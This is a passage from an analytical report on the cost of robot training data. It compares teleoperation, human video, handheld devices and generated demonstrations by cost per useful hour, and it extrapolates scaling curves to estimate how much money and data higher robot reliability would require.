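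| Human video filmed for one task | $305–430 | 0.7–1.5 on four easy tasks, with a still camera placed like the robot's | $330 ($205–615) | Moderate: full curves, but one robot |
| Everyday first-person video | $20–165 | | | Gains in pretraining, no count of robot hours saved |
| Generated, *DemoFoundry* | $92–101 | 0.6–1.3 on three tasks with rigid objects | $124 ($94–175) | Moderate: a curve for generated data, but assumed GPU times |
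| Generated, *PyRUA-DataFarm* | $81–107 | 0.4–0.7 on five tasks, if one demonstration is worth one teleoperated one | $155–265 | Weak: one amount of data |

Video filmed for one task costs about $190 an hour to record and check. Converting it with Lee and colleagues' software takes about 46 GPU-hours, which adds $140 at $3 per GPU-hour. The generated rows exclude the cost of developing the software, and the *DemoFoundry* row applies only to buyers who already have a trained video renderer.

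The data generated in *Real2Sem2Real* may be cheaper still, since about $6 of it matched 150 teleoperated demonstrations. It isn't in the table because the comparison was measured in demonstrations rather than recorded hours.

The last row comes from an experiment in which a coding agent replaced the teleoperator. The agent receives a written request and one short recording of the robot in the scene. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program to do the task. The program must pass a success test that the agent can't read. A video model then makes the simulated footage look real, generating all three camera views together so that they are consistent. A separate AI reviewer compares each video with the simulated events and rejects those that don't match.

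The team post-trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, either generated or teleoperated. The tasks were stacking cups, weighing an apple, beating a drum, putting a block in a drawer and folding a towel. Training on generated data led to 93 successes in 100 trials, compared with 84 for teleoperated data. On the towel task, generated data did at least as well as teleoperated data, even though cloth is hard to simulate.

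Setting up a task cost $26 on average, and each generated demonstration then cost $0.80, so 100 demonstrations, or about an hour of data, cost $106. The generated demonstrations averaged about 36 seconds, while the teleoperated ones lasted 11–28 seconds, depending on the task. If a generated demonstration is worth as much as a teleoperated one, an hour of generated data replaces only 0.4–0.7 hours of teleoperation.

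### Price and weight must describe the same data

A price can be divided by a weight only if both refer to the same kind of recording, processed in the same way. An easy mistake is to divide the $2–3 price of an hour of raw first-person footage, reported by The Business Times, by the weight of 1.0 from the experiment by Lee and colleagues. That gives $2–3 per useful hour, which would make human video look more than a hundred times cheaper than teleoperation.

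That weight applies to video filmed from the robot's own camera position and then converted, which costs about $330 an hour. The $2–3 price is for unchecked, unlabelled footage from cameras that move with the wearer.

Indian household video could still be good value. It costs about $20 an hour once checked and labelled, so it would need a weight of only 0.06 to match teleoperation at $350 an hour. The pretraining studies show that such video helps, but not whether it reaches that weight.

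Variety also has to match, so a weight measured on footage from many rooms shouldn't be applied to footage from one production line, even if the camera and the processing are identical. When Fang and colleagues, who combined simulation with human video, removed the varied backgrounds from their human recordings, success against an unfamiliar background fell from 80% to 20%.

*PyRUA-DataFarm* prices a teleoperated demonstration at $2.86 by assuming that it lasts as long as a generated one, but the team's own operators took 36–65 seconds to record each demonstration. With the paper's wage and overheads, that works out to about $1.10–1.70 each, so 100 teleoperated demonstrations cost $110–170 in labour rather than $286. Generating 100 demonstrations for $106 therefore saves much less than the paper's comparison implies.

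The *DemoFoundry* result also depends on how long the real demonstrations last. The $124 figure is based on an assumed length of 30 seconds. If they lasted 22 seconds, like those of Lee and colleagues, the generated data would cost about $170 per useful hour, still less than teleoperation.

### What changes the ranking

The next table shows the cost per useful hour when one assumption changes at a time. The generated column uses the *DemoFoundry* figures, the only ones for generated data that include both a measured curve and an hourly price.

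| Assumption changed | Teleoperation | Video filmed for one task | Handheld gripper | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350 | $330 | $525 | $124 |
| Wage of $3.50 instead of $40 | $95 | $235 | $205 | $124 |
| 4% of recordings rejected instead of 25% | $280 | $305 | $450 | $124 |
| People record at half the pace | $650 | $430 | $900 | $124 |
| Lowest measured weight | $350 | $470 | $700 | $175 |
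| Highest measured weight | $350 | $220 | $420 | $94 |

The wage has the largest effect. Teleoperation uses the most labour, so at Chinese wages it moves from third cheapest to cheapest. At wages below about $35 an hour, only slightly under the assumed American wage, it becomes cheaper than video filmed for one task, and below about $8 it becomes cheaper than generated data. The calculation keeps the American charge of $0.30 for formatting each demonstration. If that charge fell in line with wages, teleoperation in China would cost about $50 and still be the cheapest.

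Yield changes the ranking only among the methods that need people. Teleoperation is slightly cheaper than video when few recordings are rejected, and slightly more expensive when the usual number are. Halving everyone's pace leaves the order unchanged, but if only the teleoperators slow down, their data becomes the most expensive of the four. At $40 an hour, no improvement in yield could make teleoperation the cheapest, because a station that recorded usable data for every minute of its working day would still cost about $155 per useful hour.

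Whether video or teleoperation is cheaper also depends on the weight. With conversion included, video breaks even at a weight of about 0.94, and its measured range extends well above and below that. Handheld data remains the most expensive throughout its range. Generated data remains the cheapest unless its weight falls below about 0.3, which could happen on tasks where small errors in friction or shape matter.

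A higher price for video generation can reverse this comparison. *PyRUA-DataFarm* ran its video model on rented GPUs. With Seedance, a commercial video service, each demonstration would have cost $12–63 to render, or about $3,600 per hour of three-camera data. Generated demonstrations would then cost more than data from any other method in the table.

### Why one ranking can't settle a purchase

Comparing data sources by cost per useful hour treats them as substitutes, but one source can also supply what another lacks. Fang and colleagues tested simulation and human video on four two-armed tasks. They pretrained policies on 500 simulated demonstrations, 500 human ones, or both, and finished training every policy on 80 real demonstrations per task.

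| Pretraining data | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Human | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Simulated | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Human and simulated | 67.5% | 62.5% |

In unfamiliar scenes, adding human data to the real data gained 14 points and adding simulated data gained 19, but adding both gained 54. At the rate the team reports for one task, 500 human demonstrations take about five hours, or $200 in wages. The same demonstrations therefore added about 7 points per $100 when the buyer had only real data, and about 17 when the buyer also had the simulated data.

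The ranking also depends on where the robot will work. In the *PyRUA-DataFarm* experiment, policies trained on generated data and policies trained on teleoperated data performed similarly in the original scene. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, those trained on generated data succeeded 87 times in 100, and those trained on teleoperated data 46 times. The team had varied the table surface and lighting in the generated videos, while all the teleoperated demonstrations came from the original scene.

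When adding a second kind of data improves a result, the gain may come from having more data rather than from combining the two kinds. In *DreamFAR* (2026), an operator controls a simulated robot while a model generates its camera views in real time. Adding 75 of these simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled the result on a task with bags of chips, to 63%. But the comparison used only ten trials and didn't include 150 real demonstrations, which might have done just as well.

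### Spending until the gains are equal

A buyer who can divide a budget between two sources should compare what the next dollar buys from each:

**gain from the next hour of source A ÷ its price = gain from the next hour of source B ÷ its price**

If the next dollar spent on source A would improve the robot more than the next dollar spent on source B, moving a dollar from B to A improves the robot at no extra cost. As spending on A rises, its next hour usually adds less, so the gap narrows. The best split is where the next dollar adds the same improvement from either source. A source whose first hour gives less improvement per dollar than the alternative should get no money, at least until other purchases make it more useful.

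The mixed-data results of Lee and colleagues are an example. At the prices above, a teleoperated demonstration costs $2.15 and a converted human video costs $1.15. The purchases below cover all four tasks together, and the gains are in percentage points of average success.

| Already owned, per task | Next purchase, per task | Cost | Gain | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 teleoperated | 20 more teleoperated | $172 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
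| 50 teleoperated | 50 videos | $230 | 24.1 | 10.5 |
| 50 videos | 50 more videos | $230 | 16.1 | 7.0 |
| 50 videos | 50 teleoperated | $430 | 35.7 | 8.3 |

A buyer with 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task should buy videos next. There is no result for more than 50 teleoperated demonstrations, but the last 20 added only 7.3 points per $100, and the next 20 would probably add less. A buyer who starts with 50 videos should buy teleoperated demonstrations next, even though each one costs almost twice as much as a video.

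The same pattern appears in total cost. Combining 25 teleoperated demonstrations and 25 videos per task gave 50.0% success for $330. Fifty teleoperated demonstrations gave 47.3% for $430, and 100 videos gave 51.8% for $460. Those success rates are too close to tell apart, so the mixture performed about as well for roughly a quarter less.

Each gain in the table has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the order of the rows could change if the team repeated the tests. The best split is also unknown, because the team tried only equal numbers of videos and teleoperated demonstrations. Finding it would require testing mixtures such as 40 to 10 and 10 to 40 at the same total cost. At these prices, another video is a better buy than another demonstration only if it improves the robot more than 53% as much ($1.15 ÷ $2.15).

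### Three sources at equal time

None of the studies priced above compares three or more sources at equal dollar cost. Fang and colleagues come closest with their bowl-stacking test, which gave each method the same collection time. Besides the eight-hour budget, they tested two and four hours, splitting the mixed method's time evenly between teleoperation and human recording. The mixture beat teleoperation alone at all three budgets.

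With one worker for either kind of recording, eight hours of teleoperation or of the mixture cost $320 in wages. If teleoperation needed a second worker, eight hours would cost $640 for teleoperation alone and $480 for the mixture. A test with equal budgets would then have allowed another $160 for the mixture, enough for four more hours of human recording. These figures exclude the cost of the simulation.

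### The case for each source

The argument for putting teleoperation first is that the robot itself performed every action, so the data matches what the robot can do. Construction Physics calls this the method's main benefit. Companies have acted on this argument, as AgiBot's data factories and the 10,000 hours behind π0 show, and SVRC, which sells teleoperation data, makes it openly. On this view, data should be judged by success on the target robot. The other methods often use robot data to meet that demanding standard, if only to train the software that converts human video.

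Physical Intelligence is also collecting data from a robot that does real work at a chocolate factory. Construction Physics expects deployed robots to eventually become the largest source of training data. For now, few are deployed, and they repeat the same work in similar conditions.

The strongest criticism of teleoperation comes from a personal essay, *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* (2026). It argues that most teleoperation hours add little to pretraining because they come from similar robots doing a short list of tasks in similar rooms, and that a thousand workers with cameras would cover far more situations. Ma and colleagues' comparison at equal hours supports this for new tasks, though only as measured by prediction error. The essay calls teleoperation the wrong thing to scale at every stage, but it concedes that teleoperation data is most valuable in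 post-training, and its leading examples still use some robot data there.

One of those examples actually supports robot-free devices. According to the essay, Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on about 500,000 hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices, then used one hour of robot data per task. The devices record motion measurements as well as video, so the result doesn't show that video alone would have been enough. Xiaomi took a similar approach with 100,000 hours of handheld recordings. Supporters of these devices cite robots that work reliably after a little robot data, or equal success when the robot has the collector's gripper, as in Simple AI's tests. Neither result shows that the data was cheaper, and Simple AI needed more hours of handheld data than of teleoperation.

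Companies that favour human video tend to rely on scaling curves, which show performance improving as the hours increase. EgoScale includes such curves, and Dyna Robotics has published its own. According to the essay, the humanoid maker Figure has committed to collecting more than 100,000 hours. Keechin Goh of the Singapore firm Datature told The Business Times that many robotics companies are copying the approach that worked for ChatGPT, which is to collect a lot of relevant data, pretrain a model and refine it later.

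A curve can show that more video helps without showing that video is the best use of the money. Albert Causo, who doubts how much of each hour is usable, says the most important thing is switching between vision and touch, and ordinary video records only what can be seen. High demand for video doesn't refute him, since Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs says laboratories buy imperfect footage because better data with touch and motion isn't available in quantity, and that they pay less for the footage because of its lower quality.

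Simulation's clearest successes are outside ordinary manipulation. Construction Physics cites Figure's humanoid, which learned to walk on thousands of simulated robots, and an OpenAI hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube from the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. For manipulation, supporters now compare policies trained on generated and real demonstrations on the same robot. *DemoFoundry* and *PyRUA-DataFarm* both found that the two kinds of policy performed about equally well when trained on the same number of demonstrations.

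*DREAM* (2026) uses quantity to make up for less useful demonstrations. Its software rebuilds a scene from a minute of video and generates up to 1,000 demonstrations per task. Each is worth less than a teleoperated one but takes about a tenth of the time to make. One policy model, SmolVLA, reached 80.0% success with generated data and 73.3% with teleoperation. Setup took 36 minutes for one task and 95 for the other, so generation saved time only after 73 and 168 demonstrations, respectively. The paper compares the methods by time, and most of the time spent on generated data is computer time rather than labor, so the saving in dollars could be larger.

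These positions conflict less in practice than they appear to, because they often concern different stages of training. According to the essay, Nvidia pretrained GR00T N1.7 on the roughly 20,000 hours of human video from EgoScale, added generated robot data, and used a small amount of teleoperation for post-training. Nvidia researchers also worked on *PyRUA-DataFarm*, which tries to replace that teleoperation.

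## Estimating how fast money can buy robot capability

At the current price of raw footage, the video used for DYNA-2's first eight-point rise in average success would cost about $18,000–27,000, and the video used for its last eight-point rise would cost about $1.8–2.7 million. Robotics investors could pay for at least one more tenfold increase in video. Varied places to film and time on real robots will probably run short before money does. No team has shown that more video alone makes robots reliable enough for real work.

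### The procedure

Cost per useful hour can be used to compare ways of buying the same improvement, but forecasting capability requires the cost of the improvement itself, in dollars per percentage point of success rate.

1. Choose a measure of capability, such as the share of attempts that a robot completes on a fixed set of tasks.
2. Find a curve of that measure against hours of data, with everything else held fixed, and note the smallest and largest amounts tested.
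3. Multiply the hours added at each step by the price of that kind of hour.
4. Add the cost of training compute and robot data.
5. Divide by the points gained at each step, and treat anything beyond the tested range as a guess.

The cost of a point depends partly on how tasks are scored. In EgoScale, going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video raised the score by 41 points. At $2–3 an hour, each point cost about $900–1,400, less than half as much as a point in DYNA-2's first step. But EgoScale gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, so its points were easier to earn.

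### Dollars per point for DYNA-2

The table gives prices for the four results Dyna Robotics reported for 14 tasks. The raw price is the one Manish Agarwal gave The Business Times, and the $20 price is the earlier estimate for Indian household video with automatic labels.

| Increase in video | Points gained | Raw footage at $2–3 | Per point | Processed at $20 | Per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
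| 1,000 to 10,000 hours | 8 | $18,000–27,000 | $2,300–3,400 | $180,000 | $22,500 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 17 | $180,000–270,000 | $11,000–16,000 | $1.8 million | $106,000 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours | 8 | $1.8–2.7 million | $225,000–340,000 | $18 million | $2.25 million |

These are replacement costs, since Dyna hasn't said what it paid. The footage came from data partners and Dyna's own operation, according to topicqueue. The last step would have cost $5.4–9 million at the price of raw footage a year earlier, which was $6–10 an hour.

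The estimate also leaves out training compute. If training took one GPU-hour per hour of video (an invented ratio) at $3 per GPU-hour, the last step would cost another $2.7 million, as much as the footage would cost at the top of the raw price range.

Dyna also used up to 10 hours of robot data per task, or at most 140 hours in total. At $350 an hour, that's $49,000, which is more than the raw footage cost in the first step but only about 0.3% of the $18 million for the last. The robot data was the same at every step, so it doesn't affect the cost of each increase. Dyna didn't report what spending the $18 million on teleoperation instead would achieve. It would buy about 51,000 hours, or 3,700 hours for each of the 14 tasks instead of 10. For those tasks alone, that might well have gained more than eight points. The case for the video depends on how many other tasks the same model can learn.

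### What a larger budget buys

On a logarithmic curve, the gain depends on the ratio between the new budget and the old one:

**points gained = k × log₁₀(new hours ÷ old hours)**

Here k is the gain from a tenfold increase, which averaged 11 points for DYNA-2. Doubling the budget at a constant price therefore adds 3.3 points, whether the budget starts at $20,000 or $20 million.

DYNA-2 averaged 53% with a million hours, so it would need another 37 points to reach 90%. An estimate of the hours needed for that gain depends almost entirely on which part of the curve one extends.

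| Points per tenfold increase | Hours needed for 90% | Raw footage at $2–3 | Processed at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, as in the middle step | 150 million | $300–450 million | $3 billion |
| 11, the average | 2.3 billion | $4.6–6.9 billion | $46 billion |
| 8, as in the last step | 42 billion | $84–126 billion | $840 billion |

The top row is within reach of a large company, while the bottom row requires about five hours of footage for every person alive. Each of the three rows fits one of the slopes Dyna measured, and the difference between 8 and 17 points could come from a task or two, since the lockbox task alone accounted for most of the last gain. Four data points are too few to support a forecast of a single date or price from this curve.

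### How much money there is

Robotics companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data that Inc. Russia cited from a Business Insider report. That is more than they raised in all of 2025, which was $28.7 billion according to the same article and about $27.6 billion over 1,009 deals according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*. PitchBook's category includes medical, farm and military robots, and companies also spend the money on hardware, factories and salaries.

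Known spending on data is far smaller:

- Shift, which films people in 15 countries, has paid them about $10 million in 2026, Inc. Russia reports. At its top rate of $30 an hour, that would cover about 330,000 hours, and more if most people earn less.
- Shift's parent company, microagi, raised $55 million, according to The Next Web's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*.
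- Humyn Labs has about $5.5 million in signed contracts and expects another $40–50 million, Agarwal told The Business Times.
- Customers of the data firm Encord, who include Dyna, used to order 1,000 hours of labelled recordings and now ask for 10,000 or 100,000. With labels made by hand in India, the largest of these orders would cost about $11.5 million to produce.

Even at $20 an hour, a second million-hour dataset would cost $20 million, or 0.06% of what investors put into robotics in six months. Ten million hours would cost $200 million, which the best-funded companies could afford. A billion hours would cost $20 billion, more than any single company could easily pay.

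Growth in spending matters more than its level. If investment continues at its current rate, the 2026 total will be about 2.4 times that of 2025. If data budgets also grew 2.4-fold every year, they would add about four percentage points a year on DYNA-2's average slope, and going from 53% to 90% would take almost nine years. Encord's head of robot learning, Vineet Velmurugan, says requests have grown about tenfold in a year. If budgets grew that fast, the same improvement would take less than four years. But after three and a half years of tenfold annual growth, a $20 million dataset would cost as much as a full year of all robotics investment at the current rate, so that pace can't last.

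### What runs out first

**Recorded hours** are plentiful for now. Micro1 asks each contributor for at least 10 hours of video a week and collects 160,000 hours a month, enough to match DYNA-2's million hours in about six months. Arian Sadeghi, who runs the company's robotics data business, told Yang that robots will probably need "billions of hours". Producing 2.3 billion hours in a year would take 4.8 million people filming as much as Micro1's contributors do, or about twice as many people if only half the footage is usable.

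**Varied settings** are scarcer. The people who filmed *HubEgo-100K* recorded an average of 50 minutes each. At that rate, 2.3 billion hours would need 2.8 billion people. A supplier can film each person for longer, but then more of the footage shows the same kitchen. Sadeghi says developers will need data from factories, warehouses, shops, nursing homes and hospitals because the movements differ in each, and a hospital is much harder to film in than a flat. Unusual skills are rarer still, such as those of a Shift contributor who repairs old aircraft engines in his garage in Turkey.

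A shortage of **robot operators** doesn't seem likely to limit data collection if robot data remains a small supplement to video. Ten hours of teleoperation for each of 1,000 tasks is 10,000 hours of data. Collecting that in a year would take about 22 full-time workers at a laboratory's pace, or 65–80 at the AgiBot station's pace. China alone has more than 40 state-owned centres where people operate robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). If video stopped helping and companies had to collect a million hours by teleoperation, they would need thousands of operators, which would be expensive but possible.

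**Robot testing** may be the tightest limit for a company that already has a good model, because a test can't run faster than the robot. When success is near 50%, a team needs about 4,800 trials of each of two models to distinguish a two-percentage-point gain from chance. Lee and colleagues' station recorded 76 demonstrations an hour. At that pace, one robot would take about 63 hours to test each model. More robots shorten the wait, but the team has to keep them identical and repeat the tests whenever it changes the training data.

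A company would therefore run out of money first only if the curve is as flat as DYNA-2's last step. If the curve is steeper, the company would more likely run short of new places to film. This ranking is based on arithmetic and suppliers' claims about themselves, since nobody has published a test that varied the number of places at the scale of a million hours.

### Test success and reliability

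A laundry robot that handles 500 items a day with a 90% success rate would fail 50 times a day, so someone would have to stand nearby. At 99.9%, it would fail once every two days. The success rate also falls as jobs get longer. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time finishes a 20-step job only 82% of the time.

Raising a robot's success rate from 53% to 63% removes about a fifth of its failures, while raising it from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths, though both are gains of ten percentage points. For a robot near deployment, the cost of halving the failure rate is therefore a better measure than the cost of raising the success rate by one point.

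Proving reliability also takes many more trials than reaching a benchmark score. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. At 76 trials an hour, 3,000 trials take about 40 hours for one task and about 550 hours for all 14 of Dyna's tasks. Testing all 14 would cost about $58,000 at the $105 per station-hour estimated for American teleoperation. The results would apply only to the places where the tests ran.

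The investment firm Prosus Ventures (2026) claims that current models reach 99.9% reliability on specific tasks. This is consistent with DYNA-2's average of 53%, because a company can tune a robot for months to do one job in one building, while Dyna's figure averages 14 tasks with little robot data for each. Any curve based on hours of video leaves out the cost of that tuning.

The last few per cent may need data from the robot itself, because human video mostly shows hands succeeding. The failures that remain in a good policy often depend on the machine, such as how its fingers slip or how late its motors respond, and those situations come up only when the robot tries the task. The robot can then learn from its own attempts, which works best once it already succeeds some of the time. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes an early example from 2017, in which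 researchers taught a simulated robot to hammer a nail by trial and error. The robot took 50 hours to learn with detailed rewards for each part of the task. When it started with 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and its technique was better.

Practice on a real robot can also raise success. topicqueue reports that RynnValue, a model that estimates how long a robot still needs to finish its task, raised real-robot success from 52.5% to 72.5% when a policy trained with it online. That 20-point gain is nearly what DYNA-2 got on average from two tenfold increases in video, though the tasks were different. Neither experiment shows what happens above 90% success. None of the scaling studies compared adding human video with adding robot data for a policy that already worked well, so the need for on-robot data to make the final improvements remains an inference.

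### What could shift the curve

Raw footage now costs about a third of what it did a year ago. A buyer who spends only on footage can therefore get three times as much for the same money, which adds about 5.2 points on DYNA-2's average slope. The next price cut will help less, because in the Indian estimate the person filming accounts for only $5 of the $20 cost of a processed hour. Even if the footage were free, the hour would still cost $15, and the saving would add only about 1.4 points.

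Prices could also rise again if enough suppliers leave, because those that remain can charge more. Inc. Russia reports that Sam Padilla closed his data startup, Eidon AI, because of logistics, advance payments and thin margins. He compared the industry to dropshipping, in which a shop sells goods it never stocks.

**Better conversion.** Improved software can be worth more than any of these price cuts, because it raises the value of every hour of data a company already owns. From the same 5,000 hours of video, Xiang and colleagues got 55% success with hand-motion labels and 85% with their own labels. Their tests were small, but a buyer can't get a 30-point gain from cheaper footage at current prices. Forecasts based on a fixed curve leave out such jumps, which nobody can schedule.

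**Simulation.** Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot motion in 94,200 environments, and a real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate. They simulated only rigid and jointed objects. If simulators become able to model cloth and tight contact, the shortage of varied settings would matter much less. Most experts Understanding AI interviewed doubt that simulation alone will be enough.

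**Deployed robots.** A robot that pays for itself through its work also produces training data at almost no extra cost. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would record 32 million hours of data annually, 32 times as much as DYNA-2's video. But most buyers want these robots for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

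Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots have to be useful before customers will deploy them, and companies need a lot of data to make them useful. Once robots are useful enough to deploy, the supply of data could grow quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that if capable robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The robots built in one year could then record 3–6 billion hours a year, enough for the middle row of the extrapolation above. But the current supply of precision gears would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and new factories take 6–9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Much of the recorded work would also be repetitive.

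### Forecasts built on data

The most explicit public calculation is in the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* It starts from the two trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 and assumes a robot records ten useful tokens a second. One robot working day and night would need over 6,000 years to record that many. The post multiplies this by about ten for wasted time and rounds it up to 70,000 robot-years. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 again for human video, which leaves 0.7 years. The post calls this a billion-dollar project that at least two American companies might be able to afford.

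The last two divisions are a mistake. For each year of robot data, the plan adds ten years of simulation and ten of video, for a total of 21 years, not 100. Correcting this changes the answer considerably, as does giving simulation and video a realistic transfer weight.

| How the sources combine | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| Divide by 10 twice, as in the post | 0.7 years |
| Add the hours, each worth a full robot hour | 3.3 years |
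| Add the hours, each worth 0.2 of a robot hour (an invented weight) | 14 years |

The cost rises too. The second row needs about 29 million hours of running robots and 290 million hours of video. At $105 per station-hour and $20 per hour of video, that is roughly $9 billion, excluding simulation and computing. The ratios of ten are also weak evidence. They are loosely based on how much simulated and human data researchers happened to combine with real data. An experiment that used 1,000 simulated demonstrations alongside ten real ones doesn't show that the simulated ones replaced 990 real ones.

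The post's author lists several of these assumptions, including that different kinds of data add to each other, and invites readers to change the numbers. One reader asked whether every type of robot might need its own two trillion tokens, because grasping an object differs between robots in a way that a word doesn't differ between texts. A deeper problem is that nothing shows a robot needs as many tokens as Llama 2 did.

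Velmurugan's forecast has the same weakness. He expects a home robot to need five times as much data as all of YouTube. The research firm Omdia puts YouTube at about 280,000 years of video, so the robot would need about 12 billion hours, which would cost about $245 billion at $20 an hour. With Goldberg's figure of 35,000 years, it would need 1.5 billion hours, costing about $31 billion. Both Velmurugan and Sadeghi work for companies that sell such data, so their estimates may be too high.

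Prosus Ventures bases its forecast on model performance rather than data volume. Within about a year, it expects a "GPT-3 moment", when models become reliable enough to deploy after minimal fine-tuning. It expects models that can do most simple tasks from a plain instruction a couple of years later. It says today's models generalise from dozens of hours of data. If that holds, the billions of hours are unnecessary. Prosus invests in the field, however, which may make its forecast optimistic.

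Siddharth Ramakrishnan of Scale Venture Partners doubts that anyone can make such forecasts yet, because nobody knows how much data a reliable robot needs. If it needs less than expected, he warns, data suppliers will lose their orders, and if it needs more, investors may lose interest before the robots are fit to sell. Albert Causo, whose objection is to the kind of data rather than the amount, told The Business Times that buyers will turn from plain video to recordings that include touch in six to twelve months. If he is right, the DYNA-2 curve applies to a product that the best-funded buyers will soon stop ordering in bulk.
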